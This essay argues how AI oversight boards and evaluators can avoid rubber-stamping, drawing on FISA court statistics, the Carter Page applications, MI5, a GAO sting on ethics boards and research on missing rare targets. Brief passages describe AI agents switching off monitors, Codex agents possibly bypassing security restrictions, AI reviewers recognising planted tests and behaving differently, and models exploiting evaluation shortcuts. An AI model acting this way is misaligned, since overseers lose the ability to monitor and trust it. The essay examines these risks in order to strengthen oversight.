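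Walton also noted that judges had declined only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012. He said that approval rate was higher than his own court's, although the two rates are almost identical over the court's whole history. Like Clarke's comparisons with other one-sided proceedings, this comparison can't rule out that all such courts are lenient.

### Two official counts of the same year

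In 2015 Congress ordered a fuller count of surveillance court decisions. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now reports the number of orders granted, modified and denied each year in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office counts a proposed application as denied if the government drops it because the court would not grant it as proposed. A modification is a substantive change to the proposed order, such as a shorter duration or a different description of the target. In a partial denial, the court approves some targets or methods and rejects others.

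| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 (79%) | 339 | 26 | 9 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 (71%) | 391 | 50 | 26 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 (75%) | 261 | 42 | 30 |
| 2024 | 352 | 267 (76%) | 69 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 | 15 | 3 |

The 2024 row excludes three modified certifications for a programme that targets foreigners abroad, and one application was still pending at the end of that year.

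The court refused more applications in full in 2017 than the Justice Department recorded it refusing in the 34 years to 2012. The court may have become stricter, but the 2017 figure also counts applications that the government dropped, which probably explains much of the difference.

The Department of Justice (2026) still reports the older count, and for 2025 it gave both. By the department's own count, the government filed 254 final applications. Of these, 250 sought electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250 and modified eight of them. The courts counted three more applications than the department did, and three applications denied in full. The most likely explanation is that the government never filed final versions of those three. Most of the 82 modifications also seem to have been made before the final version, so they aren't in the department's count.

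The contrast is even greater for applications for business records, a small category. The department counted three applications, all approved without modification, while the courts also counted three but recorded all of them as modified. The results differ because the two counts began at different points.

Even the fuller count leaves out some of the court's influence. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains in its report for 2024 that it counts a modification only when the proposed order changes. If a judge doubts that a target works for a foreign power, and the government answers with further evidence but the order stays the same, the office records the application as granted as proposed. Walton's 24.4 per cent included such cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the later figures.

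The share of applications granted as proposed fell from 76 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025, but this change is also hard to interpret. The judges may have become more demanding, or the government may have sent weaker or more unusual applications. A single opinion can be more informative than either percentage. In January 2025, for example, the court refused to let the government use a surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet legal requirements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a redacted version of the opinion that July, so readers could examine the court's reasons (ODNI, 2025).

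### What the judges did not know

The fuller figures support Walton's claim that the court read the applications and pushed back. They can't show whether what it read was true.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, published a review of four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected Page of acting as a Russian agent. A different judge of the court approved each application, the first in October 2016 and three renewals in 2017. Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first application.

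Among other things, the FBI omitted that another American agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and that he had reported to it on his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The agency had told the FBI this, and it gave an innocent explanation for some of the behaviour that the FBI presented as suspicious. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

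Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two of the four applications had lacked sufficient evidence. The official statistics had included all four as ordinary approvals.

Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was exceptional. He chose 29 applications from eight FBI field offices, covering October 2014 to September 2019. For each one, he asked for the file in which agents must keep a document supporting every factual statement. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the file for four of the applications. He found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and a maximum of about 65.

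The errors do not show that the 25 approvals were wrong. Horowitz did not judge whether the errors would have changed the court's decisions, and the Justice Department, after its own review, considered only a handful of them material. A wrong date or a missing document can count as an error. But the judges could not have separated the trivial errors from the serious ones, because they did not know about any of them.

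The procedure makes such errors hard to catch. A judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) explains that this finding rests on a factual statement in the government's own application. A careful reader can notice that the statement contradicts itself or that a claim has no stated source, but needs outside information to notice that an important fact is missing. In an ordinary trial the opposing party supplies that information, but a surveillance target doesn't know that the case exists.

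Horowitz could find the omissions because he had the files. For the Page review, his staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. No court could do that for every application, but the surveillance court could have asked someone to review a few that way.

The FBI's supporting files were meant to prevent errors, but a file is complete if agents can attach a document to every sentence in the application, even if they have left out the most important fact. An AI oversight body could easily reproduce this limitation. Horowitz also found that internal reviewers told field offices in advance which applications they would check, so agents could look for missing documents before the reviewers arrived.

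Congress tightened the rules in 2024. According to ODNI, every application must now include a certification that it is accurate and complete. It must also include any potentially exculpatory information the applicant knows of, unless that information would repeat what is already there. The same judge must generally review all extensions of an order against an American, which makes changes in the government's account easier to notice. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face mandatory discipline. These rules give the government stronger reasons to be honest, but the court still depends on the government to know what is in its own files and disclose it.

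### An advocate for the absent side

Congress had already given the court a partial substitute for an opposing party. Since 2015, the judges have been able to appoint an *amicus curiae* (friend of the court), an outside expert with the necessary security clearance. ODNI says the amicus gives the court legal arguments that protect privacy and civil liberties, or technical information about intelligence collection and communications.

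The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must appoint an amicus curiae, an outside adviser, when it thinks an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. A 2024 law extended a similar duty to the yearly review of the programme that targets foreigners abroad, but there the court can also decline if an appointment would probably cause undue delay.

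The surveillance court and its appeal court received 352 applications in 2024 and made seven appointments of advocates, involving five people. The Administrative Office counts each person separately even when several work on the same matter, so these figures don't give the exact share of applications in which an advocate took part, but almost all went through without one. With numbers this small, a single counting error also matters. Mauskopf (2021), then the office's director, had to correct the report for 2020 because it had missed an appointment.

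An amicus is most useful when the law is unclear. The Page applications raised familiar legal questions, and their main fault was factual, so the judges had little reason under the rule to appoint one. Even an excellent advocate would have worked mostly from the application, and would have needed the FBI's files, or somebody who had read them, to find the omissions.

Something similar would probably happen with AI monitoring data. An advocate for users could argue that a police request for six months of someone's conversations is too broad, or that a researcher could manage with summaries. The advocate could do much less if an officer left the suspect's alibi out of a request.

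### Britain's judges and inspectors

Britain puts approval and later inspection in the same organisation. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether an intelligence agency should have a warrant. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the agency can start at once, and a Commissioner has three working days to approve or refuse.

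The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles that courts apply when they review government decisions. Critics of the law feared that this would limit judges to asking whether a minister had been irrational. In 2018 guidance, the Commissioners said they would examine warrants more closely than that where fundamental rights were at stake. A Commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the organisation, to decide the matter again.

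The Commissioners refuse only a very small share of warrants, according to their office's annual reports, and so does the American court. The important difference is that the Commissioners' office also employs inspectors to review what happens after approval. They visit the agencies and police forces, read the records behind the warrants and check what officials did with the material they collected. Officials must by law give the inspectors the documents and help they need.

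Inspection did not prevent a serious failure at MI5, the domestic intelligence service. The law requires MI5 to limit who can see and copy material it collects under a warrant, and to delete the material when it no longer needs it. Commissioners approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 did this. In early 2019 MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had serious problems in one of its computer systems. Fulford sent inspectors and concluded that what MI5 had told the Commissioners was inconsistent with what it had long known. In 2023 a tribunal found that MI5 had held material unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019.

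The case resembles the Page applications, because experienced judges had again relied on an applicant who knew something they didn't. It also shows that a right to inspect isn't enough if inspectors look in the wrong places, since they can read the paperwork for many warrants without learning that a computer system never deletes anything. But once the problem was known, Fulford could send people to examine the system and demand changes before his colleagues approved more warrants. A body that only approves requests would have had to rely on MI5's assurance that it had fixed the problem.

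### The fictitious study

Critics of the surveillance court learned what its judges had missed only after an investigation. In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, tested ethics boards directly by creating a deficient request and observing how reviewers handled it.

In the United States, most medical research on people needs approval from an ethics board, formally called an institutional review board. Many boards belong to universities, but some are businesses that researchers pay for reviews. Gregory Kutz, who led GAO's undercover investigations, describes in *Human Subjects Research* (2009) how his team invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for women recovering from surgery. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human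 Testing for Profit* (2012), the official record of a March 2009 hearing, adds that surgeons were to pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen. The team based the plan on a real product that regulators withdrew after infections and deaths.

GAO sent the study to three commercial boards:

- Two rejected it. A member of one board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of the other called it junk. Their questions were so detailed that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer them.
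- The remaining board, Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for simpler wording in the patients' consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe".

Coast had rejected only one of the 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, an approval rate of 99.7 per cent, according to figures presented at the hearing. Coast was a rubber stamp, but its approval rate alone was not enough to show it. Without the approval rates of the two boards that rejected the study, a reader can't tell whether Coast's was unusual among review boards.

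The test's numbers are also less conclusive than they look. Even a board that misses only one deficient study in twenty has a 5 per cent chance of failing a single test. One approval out of three is also not a failure rate for ethics boards in general, because GAO deliberately chose boards with less burdensome paperwork.

How Coast reached its decision is much stronger evidence. The investigators falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast didn't check, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance. The doctor primarily responsible for the review told colleagues that a lack of clearance wouldn't change his recommendation. The chair relied on him and voted yes without reading the full plan. Coast's practice was to vote within 48 hours of receiving a study.

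Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, objected that his company was the victim of an elaborate fraud. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* reports his complaint that GAO had broken Virginia law by forging the medical licence, which it supplied after Coast asked for proof that the researcher had one. He has a point about the licence, since none of the three boards questioned whether it or the researcher's CV was genuine. Even the careful boards would probably have missed a competent forgery attached to a sensible study.

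But two boards recognised that the study was dangerous without detecting the fraud, because it would have been a bad study even if every document had been real. Coast discovered the fraud five months after approving the study, once the committee had asked for its records. Its staff could have caught it earlier but hadn't tried. By Dueber's account, they needed seconds to establish that the device wasn't real and four to five hours to establish that the whole study was a sham.

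After this result, Coast acknowledged weaknesses in its review and promised reforms, according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that in April 2009 Coast announced it would close once other boards had taken over its studies.

GAO also tested how easily someone could set up a board. It registered a fictitious one, whose president was a dog, with the Department of Health and Human Services and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company submitted a study that involved invasive surgery, and a coordinator at the company later said it had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround. Five other companies made enquiries.

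The department also approved the fictitious device company's formal promise to follow federal research rules, a document that named the dog's board as its reviewer. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such promises a month, and they did not check whether the information was true. Yet staff at one of the boards that rejected the gel said the company's approval number had made it look more credible. California's new register of AI auditors carries the same risk. It has a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but customers may still see a state registration number and assume that somebody has checked the auditor.

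### What carries over to AI monitoring data

A board that decides who may read users' conversations will probably advise applicants before they file a final request, to save everyone time. The surveillance court's two sets of figures show how much the board's approval rate will then depend on whether it is measured from first drafts or final requests.

The errors that Horowitz found are relevant both to police applications and to evaluators' requests for records. A board that reads a police officer's application depends on the officer's account of the investigation, as the judges depended on the FBI's. An evaluator who asks a developer for records depends on the developer in much the same way. METR's researchers could at least check OpenAI's first set of transcripts against the message board, but the judges in the Page case had no separate source.

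AI oversight bodies have an advantage here because they can check what people do with their access far more easily than whether they told the truth to get it. Horowitz's office took well over a year to review the FBI's evidence about Page, which was scattered across emails, interviews and another agency's files. But if a board lets a researcher read 200 conversations, the access log can show within minutes whether the researcher opened 2,000. The log has to cover copies as well, as the case of MI5's computer system shows, because a researcher who has exported the conversations can read them where no log records it.

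An AI board would also have different applicants. The surveillance court deals with only one, the federal government, whose lawyers return every week and would suffer if the judges stopped trusting them. The board would hear from universities, journalists, companies and police forces in many countries, and might never hear from most of them again. It would be more like the ethics boards, none of which questioned a forged licence, so checking applicants' identities would matter more for it than for the court.

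The court also has powers and protections that no AI oversight body created by contract can copy. Its judges are federal judges with life tenure, and the government needs their permission before it can lawfully begin most of the surveillance they review. A lawyer who deceives them can lose their career or go to prison. An academic who misleads a voluntary board might lose access and perhaps a job, and a developer that misleads an evaluator may face only bad publicity. The FBI's applications contained many mistakes despite the threat of prison, so a board with weaker penalties should expect more.

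Coast's commercial position is the closest match to the AI audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Coast was paid by the people whose studies it reviewed, and it advertised its speed to them. It sent out a coupon for a free review that invited researchers to "coast through your next study". An AI developer choosing an auditor under the Illinois law could also favor one that offers a quick, easy review. The medical researchers needed a board to approve their study, but a developer only needs an auditor to write a report, which the developer can redact before publication.

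## What does an evaluation body need to avoid rubber-stamping?

An evaluation body needs reviewers who have enough time to find problems, can check the developer's account against other evidence, and lose nothing by objecting. Without these conditions, even honest and competent reviewers can end up approving almost everything, because approval is usually the quickest decision and causes the least trouble.

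Rubber-stamping can occur when a board grants requests to read monitoring data without properly examining them, or when an evaluator endorses a developer's safety claims without having had a real chance to disprove them.

### How good intentions turn into routine approval

A hypothetical new board has three reviewers who together work about 420 hours a month. In the first month it receives 20 requests and can spend 21 hours on each. Two years later it receives 200 a month and has about two hours for each. The reviewers still check that every form is complete, which takes minutes, but they no longer phone the applicant's university or ask why a study needs users' names.

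Reviewers can stop scrutinizing requests without ever deciding to. They come to rely on the developer, which knows what records exist and how hard it would be to remove personal details. If the developer says it can't separate names from conversations, a reviewer with two hours to assess a request will probably believe it. Most requests are sound, so reviewers expect the next one to be sound too. If the developer once ignored a refusal, they have also learned that objecting takes a week of argument and changes nothing.

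Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its access to nonpublic models and free computing gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account, though it doesn't remove the pressure on evaluators.

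### Evaluators' staff and budgets

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars, according to CNBC (2026). Evaluators are growing quickly. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

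An evaluator can check a sample of the developer's work, so it needs fewer people than the developer, but it must have enough people and time to follow up on what the sample reveals. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio got four business days for OpenAI's Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment.

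A small budget can also make a dangerous model look safer. According to OpenAI's guidance for evaluators, when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the computing budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. An evaluator that could afford only the smaller budget would have underestimated the model even if it ran the test correctly. OpenAI recommends reporting such a result as a lower bound, which would prevent much of the false reassurance at no extra cost.

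### Why people miss rare problems

Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss violations because they seldom see one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping photographs of other objects, a rough imitation of an airport X-ray. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner after seeing many pictures without a tool.

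If the same rates applied to 10,000 safety alerts, 100 of them serious, a reviewer would miss 30 of the serious alerts instead of 7.

A later experiment suggested that many of these misses were mistaken keypresses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff showed 20 young adults 1,400 pictures each. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed without the correction key | Tools missed with the correction key |
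|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often noticed the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. However, the groups were small, and the effect has been harder to remove in more difficult searches. Later experiments with pictures more like real luggage still found extra misses even when people could correct themselves. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other remedies that failed to remove the effect, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

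How often each kind of target appears also seems to affect whether people find it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches missing signatures may therefore overlook a rarer problem, such as a false affiliation.

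Boredom may partly explain why reviewers miss rare problems. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter shifts and more varied work would help.

These results apply best to reviewers who make many quick decisions, such as those who clear a queue of chatbot alerts, and less well to a board member who spends two hours on an application. Fleck and Mitroff make a similar point about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cite a study that found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy. But Becker and colleagues cite later research in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed rare targets more often, so expertise and care don't seem to protect reviewers completely. One easy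 precaution is to let reviewers reopen their recent decisions.

### Test images in airport screening

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so X-ray machines sometimes project a stored image of a gun or bomb onto a passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight away whether they caught it. This keeps screeners expecting threats and measures how many they miss. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few and make them pass a test before they return to work.

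Laboratory evidence suggests that adding test cases with feedback helps people find rare targets if the test targets resemble the real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. The students found more of the real Ts when the session included extra displays that often or always contained one, each followed by feedback. They rarely reported a T that wasn't there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* is less encouraging about an earlier version of the method. That version was the only one of seven remedies Wolfe's team tried that worked, but it also increased false alarms. For an oversight board, a false alarm would mean refusing a sound request.

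In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had people look for both a T and an O. The extra displays helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look for that letter's shape, and they didn't inspect more of the display. Seeded requests with forged credentials might therefore do little to help a board notice requests for too many records.

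Test images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport, where screeners caught 88 per cent of the projected threats. After correcting for how they chose the images, the researchers estimate that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learned to spot the fakes, the 88 per cent would overstate how well they find real weapons. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

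People who test their own colleagues may also get inflated results. At American airports, local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, run covert tests in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that when the TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that screeners had sometimes known about the local tests, because many airports struggled to find people their screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

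The agency also recommended improvements after each six-month round of tests, but it neither required airports to adopt them nor tracked whether they did. An oversight body can make the same mistake with seeded requests if it measures its miss rate every year but never changes how it reviews.

### What each remedy costs

Suppose a board receives 800 requests a year and spends three hours on each, or 2,400 hours in all. The table gives invented but plausible costs for ten remedies.

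| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria fixed in advance | Reviewers relax the standard for an impressive applicant | Unusual requests may fit the criteria badly |
| Reasons for every decision | Reviewers approve requests they haven't read | 15 minutes each: 200 hours |
| Someone assigned to argue for refusal | The board hears only the applicant's side | Two hours on each of the 80 riskiest requests: 160 hours |
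| Blind second review | One reviewer is careless or has a blind spot | Three hours on every fifth request: 480 hours |
| Seeded requests | Reviewers stop expecting bad requests | Seven hours to write and review each of 60: 420 hours |
| Rotation of reviewers | Reviewers grow close to the people they check | Lost experience |
| Private contact with employees | The body knows only the developer's official account | Unreliable tips, and danger to the employees |
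| Audits of approved access | Applicants do something other than what they promised | Two hours on each of 100 approvals: 200 hours |
| Published dissent | Readers never learn that reviewers had doubts | Pressure on the dissenters |
| Power to suspend access or escalate | Objections change nothing | Mistaken suspensions interrupt useful work |

The five remedies with stated hours add 1,460 hours, or about 60 per cent more work. A board that adopts them without hiring anyone will have less time for each request, and lack of time is what led to rubber-stamping in the first place.

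An oversight board should set its criteria before it sees a request for monitoring data, because it is easy to find a principle afterwards that supports a decision already made. Each criterion should be specific enough for a request to fail it, for example that the stated purpose must need every type of record requested. Written reasons show whether reviewers applied the criteria, but they are useless if every approval says "the request meets our requirements". A better rule is that the reviewer must name the most serious objection and the fact that resolves it. This is hard to do without reading the request, and an auditor can easily spot copied answers.

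An evaluation body needs an assigned opponent who argues for refusal. This person can do part of what an amicus does for the American surveillance court. The role can become a formality if the same person always fills it and colleagues learn to ignore them, so board members should take turns. The opponent also needs access to the supporting documents as well as the form. The board can count how often the opponent's argument changes a decision, and drop the practice if it never does.

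There is good reason to keep a second reviewer from seeing the first reviewer's decision, though the evidence from visual search is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the extra misses and another, by Wolfe, in which a second searcher didn't. The two searchers in Wolfe's study worked together, so each may have relied on the other. This doesn't prove that separate reviews would succeed.

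**Seeded requests.** If 16 of the board's 800 real requests are deficient, the rate is 2 per cent. Adding 60 deliberately deficient requests raises it to about 9 per cent, which may keep reviewers more alert, although people in the experiments still missed many targets at a rate of 10 per cent. Somebody outside the review team should write the seeded requests, vary their faults, and keep a sealed list of them so that no data is released if the board approves one.

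A neutral party could test an evaluator by adding a few altered transcripts to the developer's records, such as one in which an agent switches off a monitor, and seeing whether the evaluator finds them. The neutral party would have to tell the evaluator which transcripts were altered before the evaluator published anything.

Rotating reviewers between applicants or developers limits the loyalties that build up over years. But Fathom's chief executive told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Someone new to a developer's systems may also take months to learn where to look. Replacing one team member at a time would keep more of that knowledge than replacing the whole team at once.

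**An evaluation body needs private contact with employees.** Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, but may risk their jobs by doing so. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni wrote after OpenAI's dismissals in October that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. Whether or not he is right, employees who share that fear are unlikely to contact an evaluator through a channel the company runs. The oversight body should run its own channel, and look for records that confirm a tip before relying on it.

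Security rules can also hinder independent evaluation. CNA reports that the METR and Redwood researchers who studied OpenAI's monitoring system had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices. OpenAI had good reason to protect its code, but few employees would criticise their managers in front of an escort.

Audits of approved access take fairly little effort because the access log already records much of what auditors need. Their main limit is that they find misuse only after somebody has read the conversations.

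An evaluation body needs to publish its reviewers' dissent. If two of five reviewers think the evidence is too thin, a report that gives only the majority's view makes the body look more certain than it is. Reviewers may hesitate to dissent if the developer can keep them off the next assessment. Publishing the vote and an unsigned minority opinion would protect them somewhat, though in a team of three the developer could probably guess who wrote it.

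**Power to suspend or escalate.** A board should be able to freeze an applicant's access immediately and justify the freeze within, say, ten days. An evaluator has no access to freeze, so it needs someone to escalate to, such as a regulator or the developer's directors. It also needs the right to return and check that problems have been fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, though one return visit could have been enough to do so.

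A body with little money should probably begin with a small batch of seeded requests and some audits of approved access. The results show how the body is failing, and so which of the more expensive remedies it needs. The body should also have the power to suspend access from the start, because an audit achieves little if the body can't stop the misuse it finds.

### AI reviewers

AI readers don't get bored the way people do, and they may be the only practical way to search millions of transcripts. But they made serious mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the AI readers' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

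His description comes from work under time pressure and includes no measured error rate. Newer models may do better. But OpenAI, which has an interest in people trusting its models, also advises evaluators to review samples every time they run an assessment, because automatic scores can reward a model for exploiting a shortcut.

An AI reader with impressive accuracy can still leave people with the original problem. Suppose it searches a million transcripts, 100 of which are serious. It catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

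- It correctly flags 90 serious transcripts and misses 10.
- It also flags about 50,000 harmless ones.
- A person who reads the flagged transcripts finds a serious one about once in every 557.

The human reviewers now have a twentieth as much to read, but serious transcripts are still very rare among those they see. If the AI reader wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 1,000, about 8 per cent of those flagged would be serious, which would make the reviewers' task much more manageable. An oversight body should therefore find out an AI reader's false alarm rate as well as its catch rate.

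An AI reviewer's errors can also spread further than a careless human's, because a blind spot in the model affects every record it reads, not just one person's share of the work. Applicants could learn which phrases make an AI reviewer more likely to approve a request, and write theirs to suit. Since models increasingly recognise tests, an AI reviewer might also detect requests planted to test it and review only those carefully.

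An AI reader also can't flag actions it never receives, which was the danger of the monitoring weakness METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. According to CNA, they also found a possible way for the company's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

AI is most useful to a board for sorting requests and finding contradictions, for example between an applicant's stated purpose and the records they want. It shouldn't approve access to people's conversations on its own. People should also read a random sample of the requests in which it found nothing wrong.

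### One request from submission to audit

In this invented example, a university researcher wants to know whether a developer's staff dismiss weapons alerts too readily when the conversation isn't in English. She asks for all 60,000 weapons alerts from the past year, with users' names, and wants to copy them to her university's server. The developer supports her request.

1. **Day 1: submission.** The board checks the request against its written criteria and marks it high risk because it includes names. A weak board sees a complete form from a respected university and expects to approve it.
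2. **Day 2: first review.** The reviewer asks why the study needs names. The researcher replies that she must be able to tell when several alerts concern the same user, and the developer says that removing names would break that link. A weak board accepts this. A careful reviewer asks one of the developer's engineers to replace the names with codes in 100 records, and the link survives.
3. **Day 4: blind second review.** A second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first one found, looks up the researcher's grants. One comes from a company that sells background checks on job applicants, and the form didn't mention it. A weak board has no second reviewer and never learns about the company.
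4. **Day 6: the case for refusal.** A board member argues that 60,000 alerts are far more than the study needs. A random sample of 1,000 in each of three languages would estimate the share of wrongly dismissed alerts to within about three percentage points. A weak board doesn't ask, because the developer has already offered all 60,000.
5. **Day 8: decision.** The board grants access to 3,000 coded alerts for 60 days, in an environment that doesn't allow copying. The researcher must disclose the grant and keep the records from the company. The board writes down its reasons. A weak board granted the original request on day 2 and is proud of its speed.
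6. **Month 3: audit.** An auditor compares the permission with the access log and finds that a research assistant opened 40 alerts outside the sample, all about one user. The board suspends the assistant's account that afternoon and asks the developer how the system allowed it. The weak board can't do this, because the records are on the university's server and its own log shows only one large download.

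None of the weak board's decisions would have looked outrageous at the time. The researcher was honest about her question, and the study was worth doing. The careful board also approved it, but on terms that exposed 57,000 fewer alerts and no names.

### When the work is urgent

Strict review can do harm by delaying safety work. If AI agents are attacking a company, its security team can't wait eight days to see the agents' transcripts. A slow review could also delay a study that would expose a dangerous gap in a developer's safeguards, leaving users at risk in the meantime.

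A board can have a faster procedure for emergencies. Two members could grant access within an hour to the records needed for the emergency, and the permission would end after three days unless a full review confirmed it. British intelligence agencies' urgent warrants work in a similar way. Applicants will be tempted to call ordinary requests urgent, so the board should publish how many requests use this procedure and how many fail the later review. It should also withhold unrelated users' names from the start, because applicants may have read the records before the full review rejects the request.

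Much of the delay in ordinary requests can come from waiting for a reviewer. The hypothetical request took eight days but only about eight hours of reviewers' time. More staff would shorten the wait without making reviews less careful. The board can also save time by assigning low-risk requests, such as those for monthly totals, to a single reviewer. A developer that knows its monitor is broken can fix it immediately without the board's permission.

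Developers create much of the urgency before a model's release, because they choose the release date and decide when to tell evaluators about it. They can often give evaluators more time by involving them earlier. Delay still has a downside if the new model is safer than the one it replaces, or if it would help people defend themselves against attacks. In that case, a developer may reasonably release the model before the evaluation is complete, as long as they don't present the unfinished evaluation as approval.

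Evaluators need to be able to report that they didn't have enough time to reach a conclusion. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra came close, because it told readers how little time the organisation had. But a developer could respond by hiring a quicker evaluator next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. A legal minimum for evaluation time would keep developers from rewarding the evaluator that asks for the fewest days.
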